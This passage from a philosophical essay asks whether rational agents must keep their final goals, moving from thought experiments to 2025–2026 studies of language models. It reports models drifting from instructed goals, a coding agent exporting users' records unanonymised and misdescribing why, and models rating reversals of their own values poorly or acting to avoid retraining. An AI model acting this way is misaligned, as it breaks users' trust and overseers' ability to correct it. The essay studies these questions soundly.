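Philosophers also disagree about whether having a goal gives someone a reason to pursue it. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) mentions a well-known "bootstrapping" objection to the view that it does. If intending to do something were enough to create a reason, a person could give herself a reason to count blades of grass just by deciding to count them. Joseph Raz, in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, denies that having a goal is or provides a reason, though he thinks worthwhile goals can affect the reasons we have. If he is right, the paperclip machine's goal does not by itself give it a reason to make paperclips or to keep wanting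 them. The machine could still be incoherent, as Marian would be if she intended to paint and never bought paint. The dispute over the paper is about whether dropping a goal is incoherent in this way.

### Ronya's cake

Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. As she gets ready for bed on Monday, she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She missed no cake on Monday, because nobody offered her any, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal. The reasoning has three premises:

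1. An agent violates means-rationality only if, at some time, it fails to take a required means to a goal it has at that time.
2. Until it gives up a goal, an agent can take every means that the goal requires of it.
3. Once it has given up the goal, it can't fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it doesn't have that one.

An agent can therefore give up a goal without ever violating means-rationality. Southan and colleagues call this the timing problem. Southan has since agreed that the name fits an earlier version of the argument better than the published one, which depends more on what means-rationality covers.

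Southan claims that an agent that gives up a goal makes no mistake about means. He doesn't deny that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, or that an agent can keep its goal for that reason.

### Marian and the button

Premise 2 is the questionable one, because achieving a goal may require keeping it. An online critic made this objection with a version of the Marian example. In this version, the wall takes two days to paint, and Marian knows that her goal will disappear before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. She paints half the wall but doesn't press the button, and the next morning she has no interest in finishing.

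The paper's reasoning implies that Marian is not irrational on either day. The critic replied that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one unless she presses it. If the button had opened a tin of paint that she needed, everyone would call not pressing it a failure to take the means to her end.

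Southan and colleagues discuss this as the "delay objection". They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself now of something you will need later, but they make an exception when what you will need is the goal itself. They argue that Marian won't have the goal by the time the wall goes unfinished, so she never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time.

The critic answered that failing to achieve a goal is different from being irrational. A careful traveller who misses her flight because of a landslide has not been irrational. A careless traveller who sets no alarm is irrational that night, even if he catches his flight because it leaves four hours late. So Marian can still be irrational even though she never fails to achieve a goal she has, because she neglected a means to the goal while she had it.

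The reason for the exception also excuses too much. Suppose a novelist wants her last book to appear after her death but never tells anyone where the manuscript is. She will have no goals when the book fails to appear, so she won't fail to achieve a goal she has at the time. But she has still plainly neglected the means. The paper's defenders could limit the exception to cases in which the missing means is the goal itself, but then they need a different reason for it.

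The objection seems to succeed against Marian. For an afternoon she wants a blue wall but knowingly doesn't press the button needed to get one. She violates the requirement even on the wide-scope reading, which lets her either press the button or give up the goal, because she does neither that afternoon.

Ronya's case is harder for the critic. She gives up her goal simply by deciding to, rather than arranging to lose it later, so there may be no time when she has the goal and neglects the means to it. A critic can reply that she still had the goal while she was deliberating and should have decided by it. But we don't usually count continuing to intend something as a means to it. If you plan to see a film and then decide to stay at home, nobody says that you neglected a means to seeing it by dropping the plan.

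A machine that rewrites its own utility function is usually more like Marian. It chooses to run some code, and it keeps its old goal until that code takes effect. Gandhi would likewise have to swallow the pill while he still cared about people. So the argument is most convincing for a person who changes her mind, and less so for the kind of machine that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

### How to count Ronya's failures

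Several critics thought the argument fits only agents that ignore the future or don't judge it by their present goal. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day for two days. It will make 10 on the first day whatever it decides, but it can also switch its goal that day to baking cakes, and then it will make no paperclips on the second. If it cares only about the first day's paperclips, both options are worth 10 and it has no reason to avoid switching. If it cares about all the paperclips it will ever make, keeping the goal is worth 20 and switching is worth 10.

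One critic allowed some exceptions. A machine that has run out of wire and can't plan ahead loses nothing by changing its goal while it sits idle. A machine that aims to make paperclips without killing anyone could drop the condition about killing if it will never be able to make more paperclips by killing. Its behaviour would stay the same, as with the harmless changes that Everitt and colleagues' theorem allows.

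Another critic applied present scoring to Ronya by counting the times that someone offers her cake and she doesn't eat it. Southan replied that the count should include only failures to achieve a goal that is still hers:

| | Keeps the goal | Abandons the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Failures by the goal she had on Monday | 0 | 1 |
| Failures by the goal she has at the time | 0 | 0 |

The critic's count favours keeping the goal, while Southan's produces a tie. Southan also doesn't score each future by whatever goal the agent will have then, which would lead Ronya to look for the easiest possible goal. On his view, abandoning a goal doesn't have to satisfy anything, as long as it leaves none of her remaining goals unsatisfied.

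Which count is right depends on what Ronya wanted. Someone who looks forward to cake tomorrow usually wants it only if she still feels like it then, so she loses nothing if her appetite goes. A mother who wants her daughter to be safe tomorrow wants this whether or not she will still care. If a pill tonight would make her indifferent, and her daughter would come to harm as a result, knowing that she wouldn't mind would not comfort her. Southan conceded in the discussion that cake isn't the best example. It makes the argument look stronger than it is, because we are happy to let an appetite lapse. The paperclip machine's goal, as its critics and defenders describe it, is for there to be more paperclips, whether or not the machine will still want them.

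Southan replied more generally that the paper concerns what rationality requires, not any particular utility function or what an agent will do. This answers critics who took the paper to say that machines will abandon their goals. But the abstract rejects a claim about tendencies, that a rational agent "will tend to preserve its goals" because doing so helps it achieve them. When Southan announced the paper, he gave a more modest conclusion, that instrumental rationality doesn't require goal preservation. That doesn't show the claim about tendencies is false, since agents may tend to do things that rationality doesn't require, just as most people take the shorter route home even when they aren't in a hurry and nothing requires them to.

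Southan also granted that a superintelligence might keep its goals for other reasons. One critic thought engineers would probably build machines that evaluate possible futures by their present goals, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that don't. Southan found this plausible but said it was narrower than Omohundro's and Bostrom's claim, which is meant to cover minds completely unlike ours.

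### Why keeping a goal looks rational

Some critics suspected that the paper treats something as a goal that isn't one. If a colleague says her goal is to finish a report but has no desire to finish it, we would doubt that it is her goal. On this view, having a goal means having a mechanism that selects whatever seems likely to achieve it, and that mechanism would also stop the agent from deciding to drop the goal. Southan, who defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, agreed that this point needed more work.

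The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related suggestion, that a tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of having an intention or a desire. But an agent could have this tendency while it has a goal and still not tend to keep the goal. For example, a man who trains for a marathon for six months and then loses interest did have the goal of running it.

Southan thinks people may have non-instrumental reasons to keep a goal. Gandhi's belief that murder is wrong may be a reason for him to refuse the pill. Someone else may be happier with consistent values, so abandoning the goal of having them would be bad for her. A machine might have neither moral beliefs nor well-being, and Omohundro and Bostrom meant their argument to cover such a machine too. If Southan is right, the Gandhi example is persuasive partly because it involves moral reasons, which can't be used to support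 the finality argument.

Southan's point also helps with an extreme case, in which Marian paints half the wall blue, loses interest overnight, starts again in green, and goes on like this for a year. By the paper's standard she may never violate means-rationality, although she never finishes a wall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses series of choices that serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems perfectly suited to them. Marian presumably has concerns that last all year, such as not wasting her time and living in a decent room, and her choices have served those badly. If a machine had no concern that lasted longer than its current goal, it would be much harder to say how a year of half-painted walls had been bad for it.

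### Random desires and a bias towards keeping them

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, tested Omohundro's and Bostrom's claims with decision theory. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. A function D assigns each possible outcome a number measuring how well it would satisfy her desires. We have no reason to expect a higher number for one outcome than for another, and knowing some of the numbers doesn't help us predict the rest. On these assumptions, if Sia chooses between two acts and faces no later choices, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

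The odds change when Sia has a later choice to make. Suppose she can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change her desires and then certainly choose a. If she cares only about a and b, she never does better by changing. If she now prefers a, she gets it either way, and if she prefers b, she gets it only by keeping her desires.

Gallow also lets Sia care about whether her desires change. There are then three outcomes she can bring about: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, or changing them and getting a. She will keep her desires if

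max(D(keep, a), D(keep, b)) > D(change, a)

The agent gets the better of two outcomes if she keeps her desires but only one outcome if she changes them, so Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If the values of the three outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability that she keeps her desires is 2/3. With n later options, the probability is n/(n + 1), or 90% when there are nine.

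This supports the finality argument without assuming that Sia wants anything in particular. But it also implies that a third of such agents would rationally change their desires in the simple case, because they happen to prefer the outcome in which they have changed. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button makes her want only to press the other. If she has three presses, she does best by pressing the left button first, which changes her goal at once, because this gives her two left presses in total, while starting with the right button gives her one.

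Gallow's calculation doesn't settle the dispute about Ronya, because Sia always chooses by the desires she has at the time. If Southan and his co-authors are right, an agent could be means-rational without choosing that way, and the odds for Sia wouldn't apply to it. Even if they are wrong, the odds cover only the decisions Gallow describes, though he expects the same mechanism to operate in many others. Gallow also assumes, for the sake of argument, that Sia's desires are random. Engineers who train a machine for a task may be more likely to give it a desire to do that task than any other desire.

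Gallow separates the question of whether something would be useful to have from the question of whether it is rational to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failing. The same is true of protecting a goal. Suppose the paperclip machine will make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 50 if it loses it. There is a 2% chance that a fault will change the goal, and the machine could remove this risk by using up wire for 30 paperclips:

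Leave the goal unprotected: 0.98 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 50 = 981

Protect it: 1,000 − 30 = 970

The machine does better to accept the risk, even by its present goal. So a machine can be biased towards keeping a goal and still do little to defend it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point about Gallow's finding that agents like Sia tend to keep their options open. They might value their options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe to preserve them.

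### Permission without a reason

If the paper is right, means-rationality permits an agent to revise its final goal but gives it no reason to. Ronya's two options tie, and a tie can't explain why she chose one of them. If a machine with only means-rationality and a single goal changed that goal, the cause would have to be a fault or something like a coin toss. The judgement that the autonomy claim requires belongs to ends-rationality, which the paper deliberately leaves out.

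The paper is more useful for defending an agent that already has a reason to revise its goal. The finality argument seems to imply that the woman who left her political cause was irrational given the goal she still had when she decided to leave, since the cause would do worse without her. But if means-rationality never required her to keep the goal, she faced no conflict between taking the means to her end and responding to the reasons against it.

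The woman can be defended even if the critics are right about Marian. Marian still wanted a blue wall when she ignored the button, whereas the woman gave up her end when she judged it unworthy. On the wide-scope reading, giving up the end is one of the two ways to stay coherent. So defenders of the autonomy claim don't need the paper's exception for goals, as long as the agent can find something wrong with its goal and stops pursuing it when it does.

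## What artificial agents have done with their goals, up to 2026

The machines in this dispute have mostly been imaginary. Nobody has built a superintelligent paperclip maker, so nobody has seen one keep its goal or give it up. But engineers have built agents that choose their own tasks, and since 2025 researchers have given goals to language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it, and then tried to draw them away from those goals. Each of these systems shows goal revision only if it passes four tests:

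1. The agent had a final goal.
2. The goal changed.
3. It changed because of reasons that the agent recognised.
4. The change lasted.

The woman who left her political cause passes all four tests. Beth, whose dean had her brainwashed into loving philosophy, did not change for a reason. Someone who resigns from a party one angry evening and returns at the next meeting has not made a lasting change. Engineers don't use these tests. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), evaluators of AI agents don't yet have a general criterion even for whether an agent has kept its goal, although several have proposed one.

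### Agents that set their own goals

In 1995 Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno proposed a definition of autonomy for software. They counted anything that serves a goal as an agent, even a simple tool while someone is using it. An autonomous agent, in their definition, generates its own goals from its motivations. Greed, for example, is a motivation that doesn't specify any particular state of the world but can lead an agent to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

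An agent like this constantly acquires new goals, each for a reason. It judges these goals by its motivations, but the definition doesn't require it to judge the motivations themselves. If it gives up on the bank and turns to fraud, it is still just as greedy. At most, it has made a vague end more specific, as Kate did with helping the sick.

Mark Witkowski and Kostas Stathis suggested in 2004 that an agent could arrive at its goals through an argument among its parts. This is closer to deliberation, because the agent can reject a goal as a result of the argument. The designer still decides which parts argue and what counts as winning.

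Some more recent agents invent tasks in order to learn. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, plays the video game Minecraft. A language model proposes each task, such as making a better pickaxe, based on what the agent is carrying and what is nearby. Nobody wrote the list of tasks in advance, but the programmers did write the overall instruction to discover as many different things as possible. Other learning agents practise whatever they are improving at fastest. If such an agent's success rate has gone from 90% to 91% at stacking blocks and from 20% to 40% at opening doors, it practises opening doors. It will stop practising that too once it no longer improves, but like the machine in Dennis's hierarchy, it never changes its root goal, which is to improve.

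Pei Wang, who has spent decades designing NARS, a general reasoning system, thinks an adaptive system can't keep all its derived goals subordinate to its original ones. NARS starts with goals from its designers or users and derives others from them, using its beliefs about the world. It never has enough knowledge or time to recheck all these derivations. So a derived goal acquires a priority of its own, and may survive after the system has given up the belief that linked it to its parent goal, or even compete with that parent. Wang compares this to the psychologist Gordon Allport's idea of the functional autonomy of motives. For example, a man who begins saving money to feel secure may later refuse to spend it even when that makes him feel insecure.

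In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, a subgoal has only the value it inherits from the goal it serves, so it can't come to be valued for its own sake. Wang argues that keeping track of where each subgoal's value comes from takes more resources than a real system has. If he is right, a system's goals can undergo lasting change without the system deciding to change them, and the finality argument doesn't rule this out. But such a change is goal drift. The miser, for example, had a reason to save and lost track of it, and he never judged that money was worth having for its own sake.

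*The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) defines general intelligence by "Work on Command", in which a machine shows its generality by taking on other people's goals. For example, someone tells a machine that is assembling one product to stop at once, then gives it the specification of another and a list of defects to avoid. The machine starts on the new product using everything it has already learnt. By this definition, the more widely a system can do this, the more general it is. The paper describes its approach as "AI as tool" rather than "AI as organism".

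The machine that Steunebrink and colleagues describe does reflect, in that it reasons about its own model of the world, repairs that model when a prediction fails, and balances the quality of its work against its deadlines. It doesn't need to evaluate whether the product is worth assembling. Müller and Cannon would say that it therefore lacks a human cognitive ability, and Steunebrink and colleagues could answer that a factory has no use for that ability. Both definitions describe something worth calling general, so the word "general" alone can't support the claim about intelligence.

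### Traders under pressure

Language models usually get their goals from written instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well four models kept to a goal they had been given. Each model managed the investments of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any other message, told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it then received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but did not order it to switch.

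The researchers compared each run under pressure with one without it. If a model put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the model's "one and only goal", greatly reduced drift.

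Another version of the experiment comes close to testing Wang's prediction. The prompt told the model to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, as a means to reducing emissions later, and then to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept some that it already held. Most of the models were worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

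The evidence is mixed on whether the models that drifted did so for reasons. The emails did contain some reasons, such as the needs of pension funds, and their content made some difference, since they worked better when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty than when they bluntly demanded a change. But Arike and colleagues also replaced a model's own earlier replies with random strings, which can't give a reason to do anything. The more of these strings a model had in its record, the more it drifted, apparently because it was continuing the pattern. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

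At the end, the researchers asked each model what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. The models' answers in this experiment agreed fairly well with their behavior, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o mini remembered its goal and was just bad at pursuing it. This doesn't show that GPT-4o mini had judged the old goal worse, because a model that continues the pattern of its purchases may also describe its goal to fit that pattern.

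Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with models up to GPT-5.1, and only GPT-4o mini drifted by more than a minor fluctuation in 30 quarters. They then had the models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running badly. Several models that had been steady, including Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued in the same direction after reading the record of its trades. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the goal in the prompt. In a harder version, which started with 32 quarters of pursuing the temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

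The models had no good reason to repeat mistakes just because another agent's record contained them. Some may have treated the record as evidence of what the instruction meant, since a more explicit prompt helped some of them, GPT-5 mini most of all. That would be a reinterpretation of the goal, like the paperclip machine's discovery that a paperclip must be usable. But many of the models identified the right goal and still failed to act on it, putting new money into the right stocks but leaving the old money where it was. Most of the same models did recover after taking over from GPT-4o mini when the task was instead to order a queue of emergency room patients.

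After 15 quarters, Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt from maximising profits to minimising emissions, without announcing the change. GPT and Gemini models took up the new goal immediately, as Work on Command requires. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old one. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models had chosen to preserve the old goal or had just not noticed the new one. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers usually switched, which fits the second explanation better.

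### Breaking an instruction for a reason

An experiment with coding assistants provides the best candidate for a change that comes from reasons. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models a series of 12 programming requests and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. One such instruction was to write passwords directly into the code for convenience. The existing code contained comments opposing this. In one, a security reviewer explained that anyone with the program's history could extract the passwords. In others, colleagues or regulators objected.

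The models mostly abandoned their instructions when the comments appealed to security or privacy, and followed them when the comments appealed to speed or convenience. GPT-5 mini changed the most. It was told to save time by skipping a security check, and by the ninth request it ignored that instruction in every run. A second model checked the transcripts for openly planned violations and found that these also rose from 0% to 100%, so GPT-5 mini was not just forgetting its instruction. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes violated an instruction that protected privacy. It was told to anonymise users' records but sometimes exported them in full, and told the user that it was doing so to preserve the data.

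The security reviewer's comment gives a good reason not to put passwords in code, and a human programmer who disobeyed because of it would have acted for a reason. It's less clear that the models weighed the comments as reasons. Some of the strongest comments relied on authority, mentioning auditors and fines, and the experiment didn't compare good arguments with bad ones from the same source. The researchers worry that someone could invent a security problem to stop a model from following a legitimate order.

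Even if the models did respond to reasons, they gave up only an instruction for one job. They seem to have judged it by values acquired in training, which the experiment didn't challenge. An employee who refuses to falsify the accounts hasn't revised her final goals either. The change also lasted only for that run, since each run started with the same instruction and the comments didn't change the trained model.

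### Whether there is a goal to revise

If the values that come from training are a model's nearest thing to final goals, we need to know whether they are definite enough for anyone to say that they have changed. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose repeatedly between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a utility function that would fit the choices. Because models sometimes answer the same question differently, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and calculated the probability that a model prefers x to y as:

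P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The formula fitted large models better than small ones. The largest had circular preferences in less than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. When they answered open-ended questions, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

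Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models to rate futures in which one of their own preferences had been reversed. Larger models tended to give lower ratings to the reversal of their strongest preferences. This is what the finality argument predicts, and it's the most direct evidence that language models value keeping their goals. But the evidence is limited to their ratings, and the researchers state that it doesn't show present models actively resisting changes to their values. A model might also give these ratings because the people whose writing it learnt from dislike the idea of losing their values, rather than because it has worked out that its goals would suffer. In some other experiments, models acted to avoid having their values changed by training.

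Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the preferences are as coherent as they look. They point out that a utility function can fit a fixed set of choices without telling us anything about new ones. So they took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. One series might run from a drug that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, asking each question 20 times. A model that cares about the drug should choose it at least as often when the drug gets better. If it chose the fourth version 50% of the time and the better fifth version 48% of the time, the series failed. These are the shares of series that passed for three sizes of the same model:

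| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is strict, since one different answer out of 20 can be enough to fail a series. Even so, the largest model did worse than the middle one, which fits poorly with the view that models become more coherent as they get larger. Every model did better when given time to reason. Reasoning may reveal preferences that a hasty answer obscures, or the model may work out a consistent preference on the spot, and the scores can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

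Other studies are similarly divided. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares the principles that four models stated with the choices they made in concrete situations, and finds that a minor change in the question's format could often reverse a choice. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) calls the cultural preferences of leading models "surprisingly erratic". By contrast, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models' answers with those from large surveys of people and reports a "crystallized value core" in the more advanced models. Both sets of findings could be right if a few broad values are stable and most particular preferences aren't.

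A model's answer may change because of something as small as a moved comma in the prompt. This affects how we interpret every other experiment, because we can't assume that a changed answer reflects a considered reason, as we might when a person with firm convictions changes her mind.

### Arguments and endorsements

Moral dilemmas offer a cleaner way to study reasons, because researchers can ask for a judgement, give an argument and ask again. Wang and Koch (2026) did this with eight models and 78 dilemmas in *Beyond Sycophancy*. One dilemma was whether it's acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others. Each model answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers then reminded the model of its answer and gave it an argument for a position on the other side of the scale.

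All eight models moved, but mostly towards positions close to their own. When the argument was for a position one or two points away, a model's average answer moved 30% to 50% of the way there. When the position was four or more points away, the average answer moved only 7% to 24% of the way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never went all the way to a distant position in 157 trials. It also rated how persuasive and clear the arguments were, and differences in these ratings explained little of the pattern. The pattern didn't appear on factual questions.

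This is compatible with weighing reasons. Someone who thinks that breaking the promise is just about acceptable may reasonably want a stronger argument for calling it monstrous than for moving one point down the scale. But Wang and Koch also found that the same position influenced a model more when they presented it as the model's own earlier answer, which they had made up. In another test, the more capable models resisted a majority of other models but gave in when the others were unanimous. A false memory gives a model no evidence about promises. Unanimity might be evidence if the others had thought independently, but they were copies of the same model arguing for positions that the researchers had assigned.

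Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without giving any arguments for it, and collected 972,000 responses. On factual questions, the models corrected a wrong answer 40.2% of the time when the endorsed answer was right, and abandoned a right answer 31.8% of the time when the endorsed answer was wrong. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow moral endorsements whether or not the endorsed answer is the better one.

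The moral result has a simpler explanation. Before any endorsement, the models chose the answer that the benchmark counts as right only 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance on questions with two possible answers. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, a push towards the benchmark's answer and a push away from it both only oppose what the model said first, so we would expect the model to change its answer equally often in both cases. The experiment shows that endorsement alone changes many moral answers, but it can't show that the models ignore reasons, because it didn't give them any.

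*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models gave fairly stable verdicts on a conflict when its wording changed superficially, but that their verdicts were highly sensitive to the point of view from which it was told. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models, and models that reason before answering, were harder to persuade. That would be good if they resisted only bad arguments.

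A better test of whether models respond to reasons would vary the quality of the argument and keep everything else the same. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) includes a design that partly does this. One model tries to change another's answer to a moral problem using only a single method, such as giving relevant information or appealing to the other model's values. Even a model with a perfect score on such a test would have changed only a judgement. A person can come to believe that eating meat is wrong and still eat it, and a model's answer on a seven-point scale is little evidence of what it would do with a budget or a password.

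### What developers ask of their models

In a 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI instructed them not to adopt goals of their own, such as self-preservation, as ends in themselves. OpenAI wanted them to pursue what their instructions and the Spec call for. This is close to Steunebrink's idea of a tool.

Some training methods make a model reflect without giving it any goals to reflect on. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a list of principles and revises it. The training pairs each request with a list chosen at random from a large pool, so the model learns to apply whatever principles it receives. It can give reasons for every revision, but given the opposite principles, it should criticise its drafts just as carefully by those.

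Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic explains its reasons for the values it describes, because it hopes Claude will endorse them on reflection and not merely comply with them. Anthropic also invites Claude to question and challenge anything in the document, and wants to know if Claude comes to disagree.

The invitation has limits. During the present period of AI development, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage its work or resist retraining to get its way, even if it is convinced that it's right. It should also never do a few things, such as help build weapons that could kill large numbers of people, however good the argument for them seems.

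The full ability to revise a goal requires, among other things, judging it and changing it. Anthropic encourages Claude to judge its values but keeps most of the power to change them. If Claude followed the constitution perfectly and concluded that one of its values was mistaken, it would say so, and the value might change if Anthropic agreed and trained a new version. It is debatable whether this counts as self-government, since Claude would be like a citizen who can petition the legislature but can't vote, and so has some influence on the law without making it.

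A model trained in this way may well say that it has examined its values and endorses them, as Beth endorsed her new values. Anthropic acknowledges that training on the constitution shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the constitution is right. We would learn more from a model that had the same training but disagreed with part of the constitution, gave good reasons, and acted on them in the ways the constitution allows.
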